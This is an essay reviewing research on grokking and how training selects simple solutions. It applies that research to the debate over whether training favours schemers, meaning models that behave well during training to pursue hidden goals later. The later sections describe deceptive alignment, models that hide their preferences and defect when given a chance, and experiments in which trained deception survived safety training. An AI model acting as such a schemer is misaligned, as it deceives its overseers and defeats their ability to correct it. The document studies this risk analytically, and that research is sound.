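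The fixed-norm experiment suggests that the effective learning rate does not explain everything. Going from 0.85 to 1.30 times the free norm cuts the effective learning rate by about a third, but multiplying the learning rate by eight more than makes up for this. If the effective learning rate alone set the timing, the network with the higher norm and learning rate should have grokked sooner. Instead, it took 16,893 steps, compared with 1,492 for the other network.

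The discrepancy probably comes from the architecture. Dividing by the norm is an exact correction only if rescaling the weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In a network without layer normalisation, larger weights also produce larger logits. Truong and colleagues found that, with layer normalisation, holding the norm of the output weights high delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two.

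A high effective learning rate is not enough either. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, the rescaled networks failed to generalise until weight decay also shrank the normalisation layers' scale parameters. They conclude that a network must both change its features and be able to reach a solution that generalises. The effective learning rate mostly concerns the first requirement, while circuit efficiency concerns which solution lasts, so the two accounts are more compatible than they first appear.

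### Small, sparse or short?

A small weight norm is only one possible meaning of "simple". A solution can also be simple because it is sparse (few of its weights are non-zero), is low-rank (its weight matrices are built from a few independent patterns), or has a short description length (it takes little code to specify). A solution can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a matrix in which every entry is 10 has a large norm but a very short description, and replacing its entries with tiny random numbers would shrink the norm but lengthen the description.

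*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties to find out which property matters for grokking. A small feed-forward network trained on addition modulo 97 grokked with weight decay, an L1 penalty (which favours sparsity) or a nuclear-norm penalty (which favours low rank). With the L1 penalty, the network generalised even though the Euclidean norm of its weights increased.

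Nanda and colleagues' failure with an L1 penalty does not show that such penalties fail in general, because their set-up differed from Notsawo and colleagues'. They used a transformer and 30% of a larger table, rather than 40% of a smaller one. The strength of the penalty also matters. Notsawo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty, so a weak penalty may need more time than a run allows. A penalty that is too strong can stop the network from fitting its training data at all.

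We can't tell from modular addition which kind of simplicity matters, because its general solution seems to have a low value under all of these penalties. The Fourier algorithm uses only a few frequencies, for example, so its main matrices have low rank. Notsawo and colleagues therefore turned to tasks where the penalties favour different answers. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has two coefficients, a and b, and the only training example requires a + 2b = 2.

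| Solution | a | b | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread out | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

When a sparse solution and one with a smaller L2 norm both fit the training data perfectly, an L1 penalty selects the sparse one and weight decay selects the other. If the true rule is sparse, weight decay then leads to the wrong answer however long training lasts.

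The same thing happened at a larger scale, when the model had to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements first and found the right list much later, as in grokking. With weight decay alone, it never found it. In a second task, filling in a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 of its entries, the nuclear-norm penalty worked and weight decay again failed. Weight decay could still produce a sudden change in the test error without the model reaching the right solution, which the paper calls "grokking without understanding".

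The kind of simplicity that weight decay rewards also depends on how the network is built. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the core coefficient is a product of two weights, u and v. For a given product c, u² + v² is smallest when u and v are equal in size, where it equals 2|c|. If the product is 4, for example, u² + v² is 8 when both weights are 2, but 17 when they are 4 and 1. Weight decay on the two weights therefore acts as an L1 penalty on their product. The same training rule can favour spread-out coefficients in a shallow model and sparse ones in a deeper model.

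### Does the description get shorter?

Description length is harder to study because no program can compute the length of the shortest possible code (the Kolmogorov complexity) for every input, so researchers have to estimate it by compression. Compressing the weights directly gives a poor estimate, because most of the compressed file stores random noise. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) first simplified the weights as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed what was left. The first step is similar to how JPEG compression removes details that the eye does not notice. By this measure, complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised.

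Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, used a different estimate and found a similar fall. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 for 100,000 steps. At each checkpoint, they sorted each layer's weights by value into four equally filled bins and cut the resulting grids into 4-by-4 blocks. A block scored low if small, randomly chosen programs often produce it, and repeated blocks added little to the total. The total stayed high for the first 1,000 steps, fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as the network began to generalise, and was lowest at the end.

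The bins depend only on the order of the weights, so shrinking a whole layer evenly does not change its score. The fall is therefore not simply weight decay making the weights smaller. Two controls support this, since the score stayed high in networks that memorised random labels, and shuffling the weights of a network that had generalised returned the score almost to its initial level. But measures of entropy and rank fell at the same time, so the experiment does not show that description length in particular drives the change. The researchers attribute the simplification to weight decay together with the implicit effects of training.

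*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) compares weight norm and description length more directly, using recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The experiments started these networks at perfect solutions to algorithmic tasks. Penalties on the weight norm pushed the networks away from these solutions, while a penalty based on description length did not. Penalising one measure therefore does not automatically reduce the other, although a low norm and a short description may go together in modular addition.

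### Simplicity with and without a penalty

The evidence so far mixes two claims. The first, which has strong support, is that training gradually moves towards solutions with less of whatever property the trainer penalises. Notsawo and colleagues' theorem covers a wide class of penalties, and the network generalises only if the general solution happens to have a low value of the chosen penalty. This preference comes from the trainer, and it favours simplicity only to the extent that the penalty measures simplicity.

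The second claim is that networks prefer simple solutions even without a penalty that favors them. The sparse-recovery task provides some evidence for this. When Notsawo and colleagues wrote each of the 100 numbers as a product of two or more weights and started from small values, gradient descent found the sparse list without any penalty. A product of small weights changes slowly at first, so the numbers with the strongest signal can grow and fit the data while the others are still near zero. Gradient descent did not find the sparse list when each number was a single weight. The preference exists, but it depends on the model's depth and starting point.

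Architecture can have an even larger effect. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* discusses an experiment in which Yıldırım (2026) fixed the length of a transformer's internal activations and limited the scale of its logits. The network then learned addition modulo 113 without weight decay and without first memorising the table. The same constraints did not speed up generalisation on S5, the reordering task, so a design that makes the general solution easy to find on one task may not help on another.

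## What does grokking say about large models and the goals that training selects?

Nearly all the evidence for circuit efficiency comes from small networks learning a single arithmetic rule. Applying this evidence to the goals of large models means assuming that efficiency still matters at that scale and that it can favour one goal over another, not just a rule over a lookup table.

### Grokking in larger models

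Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic settings, but not to produce the same sharp jump in test accuracy. In modular addition, the general and memorising circuits form two clusters with nothing in between. Predicting text requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, and the circuits for each probably differ in learning speed and efficiency. Efficiency is also harder to define for text prediction, because no single circuit gets all the training text right. Weight norm isn't the only constraint either, since circuits also interfere with each other and compete for room in the network's activations.

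Varma and colleagues suggest one case from language modelling. Induction heads are circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Singh and others found that networks trained without weight decay later stop relying on these circuits and use information stored in the weights instead, but with weight decay the induction heads stay strong. Varma and colleagues suspect that this is because induction heads are the more efficient solution, but they did not test it.

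Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. They counted a training sample as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They tuned each checkpoint lightly to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common-sense questions and specialist questions. Scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised enough text, and mathematics and code required much more memorised text than common-sense and specialist questions did.

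The OLMoE result is weaker evidence of grokking than the arithmetic curves. OLMoE saw most of its training text only once, so its loss on a passage could level off before it had trained on that passage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might call this generalisation. They also grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model started to answer them consistently, so a jump at that checkpoint is partly a result of the grouping. They matched these groups to training text by similarity of content, and the length of the delay depends on that matching.

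The OLMoE study also found signs of simplification. OLMoE sends each input through a selection of sub-networks, called experts, at every layer. After the loss on a sample had settled, the sample's route through the experts became more like the routes of other samples, and the choice of experts became more consistent from layer to layer. The model seems to use more of the same experts for different samples as it generalises. But shared routes aren't necessarily more efficient, in the sense of producing larger logits from the same weight norm. The study is about delayed generalisation and does not test efficiency.

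Grokking also depends on model size. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) reported the first example of grokking as a model gets larger, rather than as it trains for longer. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured how long small transformers of many sizes took to learn modular division well enough to answer unseen cases, and how long they took to fit an equivalent amount of random labels. Small models generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. As models grew, memorising sped up more than generalising did, and consistent grokking began near the size at which memorising became faster.

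Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the information in the labels as a fraction of what the model can store, and was about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs. If the labels would fill 40% of a model's capacity, doubling the model's size therefore reduces the time from about 1,000 epochs to about 110. These experiments measure how fast each solution develops, not how much weight it needs, and they use arithmetic rather than language.

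### The simplicity argument for schemers

A schemer, or deceptively aligned model, behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. During training it acts just like a model that has the goals its developers intended, so the training data can't determine which of the two develops. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that the outcome therefore depends on inductive bias, which probably favours the schemer.

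Hubinger considers whether the result of training depends heavily on the path it takes, or whether training converges on much the same simple solution whatever happens early on. He cites grokking as evidence for the second possibility, because the network reaches the exact algorithm after a long period of apparently aimless training. When a listener objected that grokking stops without weight decay, he replied that weight decay might be what enforces the preference for simple solutions.

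Grokking supports convergence less clearly than this suggests. Nanda and colleagues' networks settled on different frequencies, and some of Varma and colleagues' networks missed a better solution. Results also vary when two general rules fit the same data. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, models could learn to classify sequences either by counting or by hierarchical structure. Transformers learned different rules depending on training settings and random seed, while LSTMs, an older type of network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule.

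The rest of Hubinger's argument does not rely on grokking. He imagines a model as a world model, a planning procedure and a goal, and measures its simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it. An aligned model and a schemer need much the same world model and planning procedure, so they differ in the goal. An aligned model's code has to specify what its developers want, or at least where to find that out. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and work out from its world model that it should behave well for now. A more complex developer objective therefore lengthens the aligned model's code but not the schemer's.

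Hubinger accepts that the schemer needs more computation each time it acts, because it has to work out that behaving well will get it gold coins. He doubts that training penalises the extra computation much. He says nobody knows how large the schemer's advantage is. If it were 10 bits of code, fairly modest changes to training might overcome it, but an advantage of 10,000 bits might require a very different training process.

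### How much simpler is a schemer's goal?

In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith asks what "simple" means. Code length depends on the programming language, so he prefers to count the parameters that a network uses to encode an algorithm. He warns against calling a solution simple merely because it is likely, because that would make it trivially true that training favours simple solutions. He does not cite grokking.

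He then estimates the size of the advantage. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out saves at most a millionth of the model's parameters. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand what its developers want to imitate it. Both models therefore already have the concept, and the aligned model only needs a pointer from its goal to that concept. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, a pointer needs about 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the schemer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

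An advantage of 50 bits is a negligible share of the model's capacity, but its effect depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. If each extra bit halved the chance that training finds a solution, 50 bits would make the simpler goal about 10^15 times as likely. Weight decay does not work like this, since it penalises squared weights rather than bits. Hubinger's argument therefore needs evidence of how strongly training favours simpler goals, as well as evidence that it favours them.

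Carlsmith also questions whether schemers differ from other models only in their goals. A schemer has to reason about when to behave well and when to defect, which might take extra parameters. If training strongly favoured the simplest goal, it might also be expected to produce schemers with goals such as maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. He finds this implausible and concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference in simplicity may be quite small.

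### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope think this way of arguing is unsound. Their essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) is mainly about a related argument, that training should produce schemers because more goals are compatible with scheming than with alignment. They reply that far more functions memorise a training set than generalise from it, so the same reasoning predicts that networks will overfit. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 problems gets most of the others wrong, yet the network generalises.

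The essay tests the argument from simplicity in the same way. An overfitted network could output a constant on everything outside its training set, which seems simpler than getting all the answers right. By this reasoning, a preference for simplicity should produce overfitting. The essay concludes that this kind of argument is unreliable. It does not cite grokking, although its main example is an addition task.

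The parody of the simplicity argument is less convincing than the parody of the counting argument. Carlsmith pointed out in a comment on the essay that a function that fits the training data and then switches to a constant is not simple, because its description must include both the training answers and the switch.

Hubinger replied that one should count programs, not behaviours. Suppose a computer reads random bits as its program. A general rule that takes n bits to write is then 2^n times more likely than a memorising program that takes 2n bits, so counting programs correctly predicts generalisation. Hubinger calls the absence of overfitting "the entire reason why deceptive alignment is likely", because he regards deception as another simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

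The same calculation can favour schemers even if the simplest aligned goal is shorter than any complete deceptive one. Suppose the aligned goal takes 50 bits and a deceptive goal takes 70, with 30 to make it a long-term goal and 40 to specify what it is about. If any choice of those 40 bits works, the schemers have a combined probability of 2^−30, about a million times the aligned goal's 2^−50. One of the essay's authors replied that this assumes a preference for short programs, which there is no reason to expect neural networks to have.

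Hubinger's reply defeats the parody, because a consistent preference for short programs would not predict overfitting, but the reply does not establish that networks have this preference or that it extends to goals.

### Two arguments from grokking itself

Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, had earlier used grokking to argue that gradient descent prefers general circuits, meaning circuits that handle many training examples, whether or not they work on new ones. He reasons that every training example a circuit gets right reinforces it, so a general circuit gets more reinforcement than a circuit that stores the answer to one example.

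Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the circuit-efficiency paper, objected in the comments that merging small circuits into larger ones should produce smooth progress. He thought that grokking occurs only when there is no useful step between memorising and the true rule. On alignment, Pope suggests only tentatively that a drive to generalise might lead an AI towards a universal ethics or influence its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from the training data. Pope's mechanism gives no reason to expect either a schemer or an aligned model, because both would get every training example right.

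*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* makes a more direct argument about a model that has memorised how to act in a complex environment. A circuit that plans towards a goal could replace some of the memorised actions whenever they are more complex than the planner plus a description of when to use it. The planner only has to match the memorised behaviour, so its preferences in other situations could be anything, and it might learn to hide them.

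In a comment on the post, LawrenceC objected that the set-ups that produce grokking differ materially from language-model training. Replacing memory with planning resembles what circuit efficiency explains, since one compact mechanism takes over from many stored answers. But grokking shows at most why training might favor a planner. It doesn't show what the planner would plan for, so the arbitrary preferences are an additional assumption.

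### Can circuit efficiency choose between goals?

None of these works applies circuit efficiency to the question of whether training selects an aligned model or a schemer, so the discussion below tests that inference rather than reporting a published result.

Memorising loses to a general rule because it needs larger weights as the training set grows. But an aligned model and a capable schemer would both get each new example right, so neither would have to change. More data therefore need not favour either one, and there may be no critical dataset size at which one overtakes the other. The remaining difference is in how large the weights must be to implement each one, which nobody has measured.

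Even a measured difference in norm between an aligned network and a scheming one would be hard to interpret. In Varma and colleagues' simplified model, a circuit with a 1% smaller norm gets only about 3% more weight than its rival when κ = 1.2, but gets all the weight when κ is above 2. The simplified model also treats the circuits as separate, whereas an aligned network and a scheming one would presumably share most of their parameters.

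Other theories of simplicity could still favour one of them. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, warn that training might prefer a simple misaligned solution to a complex aligned one. They cite Nanda and colleagues for the structure inside trained networks, but base the warning on Bayesian statistics. In their approximation, the odds in favour of the simple solution are

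n^d × e^(−ng)

where n is the number of examples, d is how much more complex the aligned solution is by their measure, and g is how much worse the simple one fits. With d = 10 and g = 0.001, the simple solution stays ahead until about 117,000 examples. If both fit equally well, g is zero and more data only strengthens the preference for the simpler one. But this result describes ideal Bayesian inference, which gradient descent may not follow, and it does not tell us which solution is simpler.

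The best argument that training favors the schemer is that human wishes may be too irregular to state compactly. A model that wants the right things directly might need a new correction for each new kind of situation, so its complexity would grow with the data, much as a lookup table's does. The schemer could work out the corrections from its knowledge of its developers. However, an aligned model could use the same knowledge if its goal were to do what the developers intend. Hubinger answers that such a goal is hard to specify. Just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will sometimes follow the wrong animal, a model could end up with the wrong target, and ruling out every such mistake may take a lot of code.

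On the other hand, the schemer's long-term goal and its watch for a chance to defect seem to do nothing to improve its answers in training. Weight decay should therefore shrink any weights that serve only those purposes, as it removes leftover memorisation after grokking. But there may be few such weights. Hubinger argues that a schemer reuses planning abilities that the model needs anyway, and works out how to behave each time it runs instead of storing the conclusion.

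Hubinger's closest evidence comes from models that he and others trained to deceive. Further safety training removed the deception from small models but not from large ones. A critic replied that the researchers had trained the deception in directly, so the result may not apply to deception that arises from a model's own goals. The experiment also did not compare the efficiency of the two solutions.

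A better test would adapt Varma and colleagues' comparison of norms. Researchers could train some models to pursue a task for its own sake and others to pursue it as a means to an unrelated goal, then compare the weight norms each type needs to produce the same logits. They could then continue training with weight decay to see whether one type turns into the other while the training loss stays flat. Checking which goal a model has would be hard, since both types behave identically on the training data.
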